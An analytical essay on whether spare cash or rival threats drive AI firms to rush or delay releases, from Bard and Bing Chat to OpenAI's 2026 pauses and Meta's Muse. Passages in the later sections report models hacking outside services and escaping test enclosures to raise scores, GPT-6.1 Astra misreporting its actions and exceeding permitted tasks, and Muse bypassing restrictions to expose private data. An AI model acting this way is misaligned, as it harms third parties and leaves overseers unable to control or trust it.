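The firm's bank balance matters in the example if it has no other way to pay for tests. Suppose some tests cost 3, take no extra time, and cut the expected loss from 8 to 2. They are worth having, but a startup that has no cash and can't borrow will have to launch without them. Or suppose a firm must repay debts of 70 this year. If it waits and earns only 60, it goes bankrupt, so it must launch whatever its managers think of the product. The slack view is right about firms like these. Having more money removes one reason to hurry, but the threatened firm in the example still has 17 other reasons.

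Wealth could also matter if managers value safety for its own sake. Managers who would give up 20 to avoid releasing an unready chatbot would wait, since waiting costs only 17. They may be more willing to give up that money with 500 in the bank, just as a rich person can more easily give away $100.

So the slack view holds only if managers care about safety beyond its effect on profit and have the authority to act on it. Google had people like this, and its review committee had turned down a potentially lucrative lending project on ethical grounds. But Pichai, not those reviewers, set the company's priorities in December 2022, with the approval of two founders who could outvote all other shareholders.

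### What Nadella said about search

Nadella told the journalist Joanna Stern, "All I need is a few more users," according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. He added that Google had to keep all of its users and all of its gross margin, which is the revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. He called search the most profitable category on Earth and said he was looking forward to the contest.

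This also explains why Microsoft could hurry with no rival threatening it. Its search business was small, so it had little to replace and most of the market still to win. In the example, a firm that earns 5 from search, could gain 15 by launching first, and risks the same 8 would launch even if nobody else had a chatbot.

Nadella's hope of making Google "dance" reflects the same calculation. He called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" in search, according to Fortune (2023), and told another interviewer that it would now "have to innovate" (TechCentral). If chatbots made search less profitable, Microsoft could benefit even as the whole market shrank. He was also promoting a product that week, and saying that Google had a problem was a natural way to unsettle a rival.

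But an outside investment analyst named Summerlin saw the same problem. He argued that Microsoft could force Google to add a search feature that would "drain it financially", because the cost of a chatbot answer was "significantly higher" than that of an ordinary search and nobody yet knew how to earn advertising money from chatbot answers (Fortune (2023)). He did not give a figure for the difference in cost.

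The question Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley raised on Microsoft's launch-day call gives a sense of the scale. At two cents an answer and ten billion searches a day, chatbot answers would cost $200m a day, or $73bn a year, nearly all of Alphabet's operating income for 2022. Google would never have needed to answer every search that way, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Still, it suggests why launching in the example leaves the firm with 85 rather than 100. Google stood to lose money whether it launched or waited, and it had to guess which loss would be larger.

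Google may have kept Bard apart from its search engine at first because a separate chatbot didn't add a cost to every search.

### Samsung's contract

In April 2023 the press reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. Meyer puts the contract at $3bn a year, less than 2% of Google's search revenue for 2022. Google asked its staff to help with a pitch to keep Samsung, and one replied, "Wow, okay, that's wild." Alphabet's shares fell by more than 3% on the day of the report.

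The news about Samsung broke almost four weeks after Bard's launch, and if it still surprised Google's staff so much, Samsung can't have caused the rush to release Bard. The news is more important as an example of how Google could lose users permanently. MacKenzie estimates that changing a phone's search engine takes about 20 seconds, but people mostly keep the one their phone came with, so a single phone maker's decision can move millions of people at once.

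Samsung's contract was also much smaller than Apple's. Google paid Apple around $20bn in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, and a witness for Google reportedly said Apple received 36% of the resulting advertising revenue. If both figures are right, the agreement brought in about $55bn, a third of Google's search revenue. A Google executive who heard that Samsung was wavering would surely have thought of Apple next.

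Google's managers may have had less reason to worry. Mozilla has repeatedly tried other default search engines in Firefox, and large proportions of its users switched back to Google, often almost immediately. A phone maker that moved its customers to Bing might have seen the same result. So Samsung's reported interest in Bing is good evidence that the threat felt real in the spring of 2023, but weaker evidence of how much damage a switch could have done.

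### Does the first to launch win?

Sam Schillace made the most forceful case for hurrying in an email to his Microsoft colleagues, quoted by Communications Today. When technology shifts suddenly, he argued, the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term "just because they got started first", sometimes with a head start of weeks. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to hold back at such a time over faults that the company could fix later.

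He wrote the email in March 2023, after Microsoft had launched Bing Chat, so it can't have influenced the decision to launch. It suggests how at least one senior person at Microsoft was thinking during the race.

Parts of his argument are sensible. Microsoft did fix Bing Chat's long, hostile conversations within two weeks by limiting the number of exchanges. But the email gave no way to tell in advance which faults a company can fix later. An update that corrects a chatbot's answers can't undo what someone has already done because of a wrong one.

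The evidence for the rest of the claim is weak, at least in search. Eight months after the launch, Fortune (2023) described Bing as "still a bit player" despite the $13bn Microsoft had spent on its partnership with OpenAI. Nadella called his February talk "exuberance" when he testified that autumn in the antitrust case against Google. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reports that he described someone with 3% of the market who hoped for perhaps 3.5%. At $2bn of revenue per percentage point, the extra half point would have brought in about $1bn a year, or roughly 0.5% of Microsoft's revenue.

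Nadella had a motive to be pessimistic in court about competing with Google, since Microsoft stood to benefit if the judge found Google's dominance unbreakable. He testified that AI would give newcomers to web search no advantage, and called the business the "biggest no-fly zone of all" (Search Engine Land's *Microsoft CEO*). But Bing's market share was small regardless of what he said in court.

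Google opened Bard six weeks after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, yet it earned nearly $200bn from search advertising in 2024, according to MacKenzie, about a fifth more than in 2022. This counts against Schillace's idea that a few weeks could decide the outcome. It doesn't prove that Google could safely have waited another year, because we don't know how many users it would have lost by launching in 2024.

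Microsoft gained more in cloud computing. In the quarter to September 2023, revenue from Azure, its cloud service, grew by 29%, partly because customers wanted OpenAI's technology, while Google's cloud revenue grew by 22%. In *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, Meyer (2023) thought Microsoft was benefiting from releasing AI tools before anyone had solved problems such as invented facts, but warned against reading too much into one quarter. The gain may also have come from exclusive access to popular models, which would have helped Microsoft's cloud business even without a hurried chatbot in Bing.

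ChatGPT supports Schillace's advice better than Bing Chat does. It was the first such chatbot to reach a mass audience, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by April 2023. But this makes his advice odd for Microsoft, which had already missed the chance to be first.

Economists who study patent races find that an early lead is decisive only under certain conditions. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) describes models without luck in which a tiny advantage lets the leader drive out its rival. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race, where the boat in front can block the wind of the boats behind. If success depends partly on luck, a follower can catch up or overtake, and sometimes has good reason to work harder than a leader who is coasting.

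The best argument for Schillace's view is probably that launching early lets a company learn from its users. Search companies improve their results this way, for example by tracking when people quickly return from a link that didn't help them. But Google already had most of the world's searchers, so being six weeks late with a chatbot still left it with plenty of users to learn from.

Being first wasn't a lasting advantage in search either. Google came later and overtook older search engines that spam had made unreliable. Nadella cited this precedent in February 2023, when he told TechCentral that the new opportunity was "a little bit like" the one Google had once had against AltaVista, an earlier search engine.

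### How organisations behave with spare money or under threat

The economists treat a firm as a single decision-maker. Researchers who study organisations start from the fact that a firm is made up of many people with different aims, and they disagree about how spare money and danger affect it.

The classic account of slack is Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). It defines slack as the resources a firm has beyond what it must pay to keep its workers, shareholders and others involved. Slack protects a firm in bad years, and in good years it pays for projects that managers could not justify if money were tight. Microsoft's $1bn investment in OpenAI in 2019 looks like a project of this kind. By this account, spare money leads to more experiments, but a firm won't necessarily spend it on testing them.

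Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested the link between slack and innovation in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), using a survey of 264 departments in two multinational companies. They measured slack by asking managers how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or its budget. Departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. Nohria and Gulati argued that slack encourages people to experiment but also weakens discipline, so a department with too much carries on with poor projects.

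Nohria and Gulati's study implies that rich departments can be less strict with themselves. This is at most a reason to doubt the view that slack and discipline go together, because the study counted innovations rather than accidents, and a department that can spare a tenth of its budget is very different from a company with Alphabet's cash.

Cyert and March thought that managers look for new solutions when results fall short of a target, starting with whatever is close to hand. They also thought that managers base their targets partly on the firm's own past and partly on what similar firms achieve. This helps explain how Google's managers could feel they were failing while the firm was still very profitable, since its margin had fallen and OpenAI was getting so much attention. When they looked for a solution, LaMDA was the closest to hand.

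Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton expected nearly the opposite in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). Drawing on studies of individuals, groups and organisations, they argued that people under threat take in less information and fall back on what they know best, and that control moves to the top. A threatened firm would therefore become more rigid, which is dangerous if its environment has changed.

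Google did some of both. It released the kind of product it had refused to release for almost three years, so its product decisions were not rigid. But control moved to the top, as the founders returned to meetings and Walker told senior executives to "get in line". Decision-makers also seem to have received less information, if the *New York Times* is right that Gennai removed her reviewers' recommendation to block Bard before the document reached them.

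This is a serious problem for the worked example, which assumes the firm knows that its expected loss is 8. Launching serves the threatened firm's own interests as long as the expected loss is below 25. Suppose the expected loss is really 30, and the employees who know this can't tell the people in charge. The firm launches expecting to end up with 77, but on average it will end up with 55, less than the 60 it would have kept by waiting.

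## Do AI firms with less money or less to fear behave differently?

Google and Microsoft were rich when they hurried, so their launches can't show whether a poorer firm would have hurried more. Other AI firms allow that comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on investors for most of the period, while Meta and Apple had large profits from older businesses. In 2026, several of these firms postponed or stopped work even though they had strong rivals.

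### Sorting the cases

In the table below, a firm counts as rich if profits from an older business could pay for its AI work, and as dependent on investors if they could not. It counts as threatened if, at the time of the decision, its managers had good reason to fear losing customers to a rival's product.

| | Little threat from a rival | Strong threat from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | Google keeps LaMDA from the public (2021–22); Microsoft hurries towards Bing Chat (2022); Meta releases BlenderBot, then releases and withdraws Galactica (2022) | Google hurries Bard (2023); Apple has no chatbot to release (2023); Meta delays its Muse agent for months, then launches it despite staff complaints (2026) |
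| Dependent on investors | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (2022) | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 during a "code red" (2025); OpenAI twice pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (2026); Anthropic delays training its next model (2026) |

Three of the four combinations of money and threat include cases of both haste and restraint, so those two factors alone don't determine whether a company rushes. The fourth includes only ChatGPT, which may not belong there because, although no other company had opened a comparable chatbot to everyone by November 2022, OpenAI may have expected one to do so soon.

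Some of the other placements are also debatable. OpenAI is in the bottom row because it had promised to spend far more than it earned, but investors were eager to fund it, which gave it some financial slack even while it lost money. Anthropic had just raised a huge sum when it announced its delay. Meta is listed under "strong threat" for 2026 because it was competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for AI users, but none of them had an obvious way to take its advertising business.

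### Meta before ChatGPT

Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot about three months before ChatGPT, but few people cared. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring because "it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If a user asked about religion, for example, BlenderBot would change the subject, while ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress. LeCun's explanation is flattering to Meta because it blames the failure of his own company's product on too much care. BlenderBot still made racist comments in August 2022, and Meta defended it and left it up.

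In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a tool that summarised scientific research, and withdrew it after three days when critics pointed out that its summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased. Meta was a rich firm, and it released Galactica before ChatGPT came out, so it was not reacting to that rival.

Meta employees had to answer questions about possible risks before they launched a product or published research. Public relations staff reviewed some projects, and compliance experts checked whether products met a 2011 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission about users' data. These checks seem better suited to preventing a scandal or a privacy violation than to finding a false summary of a chemistry paper. The Inquirer doesn't report whether anyone at Meta had warned against releasing Galactica, so the release may have been due to poor testing rather than haste.

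Withdrawing Galactica was also much easier than withdrawing Bing Chat would have been. Microsoft hoped to win part of the search market with Bing Chat, and kept it running in February 2023 through worse publicity than Galactica received. Meta had no comparable business that depended on Galactica.

One Google employee thought the public scrutinised ChatGPT less because OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the big companies. If so, an outsider could easily mistake the effect of a rich firm's reputation for the effect of its wealth.

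After ChatGPT's success, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Joelle Pineau, who managed its fundamental AI research, said Meta wanted efficient reviews but that the priority was "to make the right decisions".

### Why Apple's wait is weak evidence

Apple had no chatbot like ChatGPT when Google and Microsoft released theirs. It may have had nothing to rush out, so it is not a clear example of a rich company taking its time.

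*How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, blames the design of Apple's voice assistant, Siri. Siri matched questions against an enormous list of keywords in several languages. Each new feature made the list longer, and some required engineers to rebuild the whole database. Apple therefore updated Siri rarely and could not easily turn it into something like ChatGPT.

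A delay is evidence of caution only if the firm had something it could have released. Google had LaMDA, but Apple had nothing it could have released, at least in early 2023. It's also unclear that chatbots threatened Apple, since people who use them still need a phone.

The Amazon division that makes the Alexa assistant lost billions of dollars in 2022, and layoffs reportedly hit it hard. Managers at a rich company can feel short of money when their own division is struggling. The heads of Microsoft's shrinking Windows and devices division may have felt this way when they launched Bing Chat.

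### OpenAI's code red

By late 2025 Google was threatening OpenAI. In November it released a new model, Gemini 3, in many of its products on the first day, and said this was its fastest-ever deployment into Search, according to Fortune (2025). About two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's employees, writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

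The slack view predicts that OpenAI would cut corners here if anywhere. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, wrote that Altman seemed to fear that OpenAI could not pay for $1.4tn in deals if ChatGPT fell out of favour. Those deals were worth nearly 19 times Alphabet's 2022 operating income. OpenAI might have struggled to survive a loss of users that Alphabet could have absorbed.

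Yet OpenAI's code red seems to have been mostly about which projects people worked on. Altman postponed several projects, including the company's advertising plans, and told teams to pause work on the video app Sora 2 so they could improve ChatGPT. By delaying advertising, he gave up potential short-term income to keep users. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said its leaders had declared code reds before to focus everyone on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Google's code red, by contrast, came with a fast-track ethics review and a plan to accept more risk.

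*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some OpenAI employees asked the company to delay GPT-5.2 so that it could improve the model, but not what they wanted to improve. They may have been worried about safety, or they may have wanted a faster or cleverer model to compete with Gemini 3. Google's reviewers, by contrast, judged that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm.

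Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer and business products, said the code red had helped but denied that it had determined the release date. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that some business customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks. If so, OpenAI had finished the model before Altman's memo. The customers, including the note-taking company Notion and the legal startup Harvey, were testing its performance, so their tests are little evidence of how carefully OpenAI tested its safety.

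Simo also said GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models in almost every respect, including its replies to people at risk of harming themselves. On the day it was released, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT's conversations with a troubled user had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The suit can't have been about GPT-5.2, but it shows that OpenAI had reason to care about more than Gemini's test scores.

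OpenAI was in a hurry to release GPT-5.2, and some of its employees would have preferred to wait, but there is no good evidence that it skipped a safety check. The evidence against Google and Microsoft is stronger, although both were far richer. The difference may partly reflect how thoroughly journalists investigated each launch. The *New York Times* and Bloomberg spoke to dozens of insiders about the 2023 launches, and a similar investigation of GPT-5.2 might make OpenAI look worse.

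### OpenAI pauses training twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Fortune (2026). The models were trying to score higher on a test of their cybersecurity skills. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

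In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited the hack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity under the company's own rules for dangerous abilities.

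OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". It gave no total but estimated that monitoring a model's activity added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. That is a considerable expense for a company with OpenAI's commitments, and spare profits cannot explain it.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found unknown faults that let them escape their enclosures, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the faults and restarted training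 on 1 October.

So the short pause was useful, but it may not have been long enough. Later in October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. NDTV doesn't report whether OpenAI had fixed them before it resumed training.

Axios described the AI companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if they all slowed down. OpenAI's decision to stop alone looks irrational on this account, but the hack had made carrying on more dangerous for the company itself. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have sued or complained publicly.

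The economists' profit comparison can explain this. In the earlier example of a threatened firm, launching early was worthwhile only if the expected loss from a scandal was below 25. A serious incident can raise the managers' estimate of that loss above 25, even if the company is no richer and its rivals are no weaker.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it gave a false account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks, without checking first.

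GPT-6.1 Astra was in some ways the better product. It could finish more demanding tasks without help and wrote better, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up at an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this involved a trade-off, because a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also do so when it should stop and ask.

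OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest counterpart to the Bard decision. OpenAI had a launch date and strong competition, but its tests showed that the product was not good enough. It announced the decision one day before its annual conference for software developers, whose business it competes for with Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Google released Bard in March 2023 even though it had far more money.

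However, OpenAI had less to lose by waiting than Google did. It already had GPT-6 Astra, so waiting meant giving up an improvement, while Google in early 2023 had no chatbot open to the public. The faults were also of a kind that paying customers would hate, because a business that lets an agent work unsupervised needs to know what the agent did.

OpenAI was also under close scrutiny. One of its experimental models had accessed an Australian health system's database, and earlier that month Altman had joined calls for slower AI development. Releasing a model that his staff had found more deceptive would have been embarrassing.

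### Meta delays Muse, then launches it

Meta's Muse agent can send emails, make payments and book travel for its users. To do this it needs access to their other apps, which makes its mistakes more serious than a chatbot's. In The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps*, Vishal Shah, a vice-president at Meta, said the company had delayed Muse in April 2026 to make it more secure. Meta released it in the US on 8 September, after Shah's team judged that it met the company's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy.

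In the same week, employees were still reporting serious faults. After someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. It also uploaded sensitive information without permission. Other employees were impressed, and one called it "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon because it had helped so much with the travel arrangements.

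More complaints followed in November. Employees feared that Muse was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) describes one woman who got a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

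Meta was careful for several months and then launched Muse, which some of its staff thought unsafe. Muse might have been much worse if Meta had released it in April, so the delay may still have done a lot of good. But Meta chose not to spend another few months on it, although its profits could have paid for the work.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote a week after the launch that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful. They face legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm, and people will stop using agents that don't do what they want, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither reason depends on having money to spare. Zuckerberg was also arguing that companies can slow down on their own when necessary, and the Muse delay conveniently supported that argument.

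### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would start training its next major model in January instead of November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

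Anthropic raised $81bn when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later, it announced that it was delaying the training of its latest model. This timing is consistent with the idea that spare money makes a firm careful.

But in September, before the money arrived, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Selling shares also gave Anthropic new owners who might object to a delay. The company's market value fell from $2tn on its first day of trading to about $1.3tn by the time of the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the delays as costly. And in February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause, so it could have carried on without breaking a promise.

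Lead time may have mattered more than cash. Amodei said six weeks was a substantial delay in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, but a company only two weeks ahead would fall behind its rivals.

Amodei also wants laws that would require outside tests and let regulators block unsafe models. Such laws would slow Anthropic's rivals too, so its delay, though real, may be partly an attempt to persuade governments to act.

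### Money, incidents, law or public pressure?

In 2026, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would at first release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, according to The Information. He thought complying was the best way to get the model to everyone soon. Anthropic had similarly limited its Mythos model, which had powerful cybersecurity abilities, to selected partners in April.

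| Restraint in 2026 | Money | An incident | Law or government | Public pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta delays Muse from April | Possible | Not the summer's hacks, which Meta learned of later | Fear of liability, by Zuckerberg's account | Little sign |
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | Unlikely | Little sign | Yes, by Altman's account | Little sign |
| OpenAI's pause in the summer | Unlikely | Yes | Possible fear of liability | Possible |
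| OpenAI's pause in September | Unlikely | Yes | Possible fear of liability | Likely |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unlikely | Indirectly | Possible | Likely |
| Anthropic delays training | Possible | Not directly, by Amodei's account | Possible | Likely |

Incidents and official requests explain more of these decisions than money does. OpenAI had the least money to spare of the firms in the table, but it accounted for most of the restraint. It had also caused the worst of the known incidents, so its restraint isn't evidence that being short of money makes a firm careful.

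Google's conduct in the same year suggests that wealth doesn't make a company more open about its mistakes. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. Google may have slowed some of its work after the hacks without telling anyone.

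The cases of 2026 also suggest that a strong rival doesn't always make a firm hurry. OpenAI faced a greater threat from rivals in September 2026 than Microsoft had in the summer of 2022, yet OpenAI shelved a model, while Microsoft had rushed to put one in every product. A recent disaster or a regulator can give a firm a stronger reason to stop than a rival gives it to hurry.

### The delays nobody hears about

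Hurried launches are easier to notice than delays, because users can publish a faulty product's mistakes and employees who objected to the release have a reason to talk to journalists. If a company quietly waits another three months, there may be nothing to report. The public learned most of what it knows about Google's decision to hold back LaMDA only after ChatGPT made it look like a mistake.

Uneven press coverage can badly distort how often firms appear to rush. Suppose AI firms made 100 release decisions, waiting in 80 cases and rushing in 20, and the press heard about half of the rushed launches but only a tenth of the delays. It would report ten rushed launches and eight delays. A reader would think firms rushed more than half the time, when they did so only a fifth of the time.

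In 2026 there may have been a bias in the other direction too. Because so many people were worried about AI, delays had become good publicity, and Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei all wrote publicly about their own. A company can also say it is holding a product back for safety when the product is late for technical reasons. Outsiders can check this only if they know what the company could have released and what its staff said about it, and for most of these delays they don't.

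## Does profit make firms more careful at all?

AI companies can delay a launch without announcing it, so press reports of launches and delays are poor evidence of whether profit makes firms more careful. Older industries have better records, because airline crashes are hard to hide and many American employers must log their workers' injuries. Economists who compared such records with firms' accounts mostly found that firms with more money to spare had somewhat fewer accidents. The slack view is therefore partly right, even though two of the world's richest companies released chatbots that some of their own staff or partners had said were not ready.

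### The case for the slack view

A company with large profits can hire more testers and keep paying them while the product earns nothing. It also has a reputation to protect, while an unknown startup has less reputation to lose. Jeff Dean gave Google's reputation as a reason for its caution with LaMDA.

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) explain why a firm short of money might cut safety spending in particular. Such spending pays for itself slowly, through fewer stoppages, fewer lawsuits and less need to pay workers extra for taking risks. Serious accidents are also rare, so managers find it hard to prove to investors that the money prevented one. A firm that needs cash this year may therefore skip safety measures that would be worth their cost in the long run. Chatbot testing has the same drawback, since the firm pays for it before the launch and nobody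 sees the mistakes it prevents.

AI developers may have less money for such tests if customers switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that, for the same amount of text, Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much as V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some customers saved up to 95% by keeping the expensive models for complex tasks and using open ones for most other work. OpenAI was considering price cuts.

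Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, estimates that open models so far account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which favours open models, and the figures come from a Mozilla report.

Dean Ball, who was head of strategic futures at OpenAI by July 2026, has explained why this worries developers. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in June, he argued that a lab earns its money in the few months after a release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay was "eating into the narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work". According to cloudmagazin (2026), he wrote in July that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" (spending on things like data centres).

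Neither remark was about safety budgets. They support the slack view only if a lab with thinner margins would cut its tests before other things, which Cohn and Wardlaw's reasoning makes plausible. But Ball also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because investors will not pay for the next model if a free one soon matches it. Someone who thinks the labs are going too fast might welcome that slowdown.

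*How do open AI models affect incentive to race* supports Ball's point about investment with a simple economic model, in which customers pay a developer only for how much better its AI model is than the best free one. In an example with invented numbers, the developer's current model has a quality of 6, the best free model has 2, and the developer could train a new model with 10. The new model would earn 8 a month instead of 4, or 40 more over ten months.

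If someone releases a free model with a quality of 8 after four months, the new model brings in 4 more a month than the old one until then. Afterwards the old model earns nothing and the new one earns only 2 a month, so the gain from training it is 16 + 12 = 28 instead of 40. If the free model had reached only 5, the gain would have stayed at 40. Better free models therefore either reduce the reward for training the next model or leave it unchanged.

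This calculation is about whether to train a model. Deciding when to release a model that is already trained is a different problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at about six months. A six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of that lead, compared with about 6% of a two-year lead. Open models may both slow investment and speed up releases.

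In *Strategic implications of openness in ai development*, the philosopher Bostrom (2017) warned that sharing source code and research could tighten the race around the arrival of advanced AI, and make it more likely that a developer could not win while using "any safety method that incurs a delay or limits performance". In a set of slides, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little and a few months ahead if they shared a lot. Because his concern was about time, a rich leader only a few months ahead would have the same problem as a poor one.

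### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline in her data had 1.3 accidents a year on average, most of them without deaths. She used a Poisson model, a standard way to analyse counts of rare events, in which

expected accidents = departures × exp(b × last year's operating margin + other factors).

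The other factors included the length of an airline's flights, its experience, its share of foreign flights, and the year. Rose used the previous year's margin so that a drop in profit caused by an accident wouldn't be mistaken for a cause of the accident.

Rose estimated b at about −0.97. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher than another's would have about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But Rose found a larger and more precise effect when she compared each airline only with itself in other years. That makes it unlikely that the result only reflects some airlines having managers who were better at both profit and safety.

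Most of the effect came from the small and medium-sized airlines. Rose found no clear link between profit and accidents at the largest ones. She suggested that they might have easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces safety rules, might watch them more closely. She had too little accident data to establish that size mattered, so she also looked at near misses and other hazards reported between 1981 and 1986. At small airlines, an extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports, though careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong.

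Google is more like the large airlines than the small ones, and even Rose's average effect would be small for it. Alphabet's margin fell by about four points in 2022, which in her model would mean about 4% more accidents. That figure shouldn't be applied to chatbots, but a change of that size could hardly explain why Google went from refusing to release any chatbot to releasing one that its reviewers thought wasn't ready.

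### Injuries in factories and mines

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the parent companies' accounts. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate was about 5.6% higher the following year. They say this difference is larger than earlier estimates of how much a union, or a government inspection that ends in a fine, improves workplace safety.

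Debt may not cause the injuries, because firms with heavy machinery can borrow against it, and heavy machinery injures people. So Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that gave some firms money or took it away for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a temporary tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared the affected firms with similar firms that were largely unaffected. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by about 8% to 12%. They admit that something else might explain these results, but it would have to explain all three, and each involved mostly different firms.

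This is good evidence that more money can improve safety. But the effect was stronger at firms with more debt, and Alphabet had nearly eight times as much cash as long-term debt when ChatGPT appeared. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that the link between large cash holdings and fewer injuries disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. They cite an earlier study by Filer and Golbe that found *fewer* safety violations at firms with more debt, although it had a small sample and did not count injuries.

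Extra profit can also come with an extra reason to hurry. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. A higher price makes a mine richer, but it also raises the value of the output lost to each hour spent on safety. They found that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. Injuries fell when a change brought in more cash without making output more valuable, but the chance to earn more from output usually had the stronger effect.

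Microsoft's conduct before Bing Chat looks similar. The company had plenty of money, and it hurried when it saw a chance to win more of the search market.

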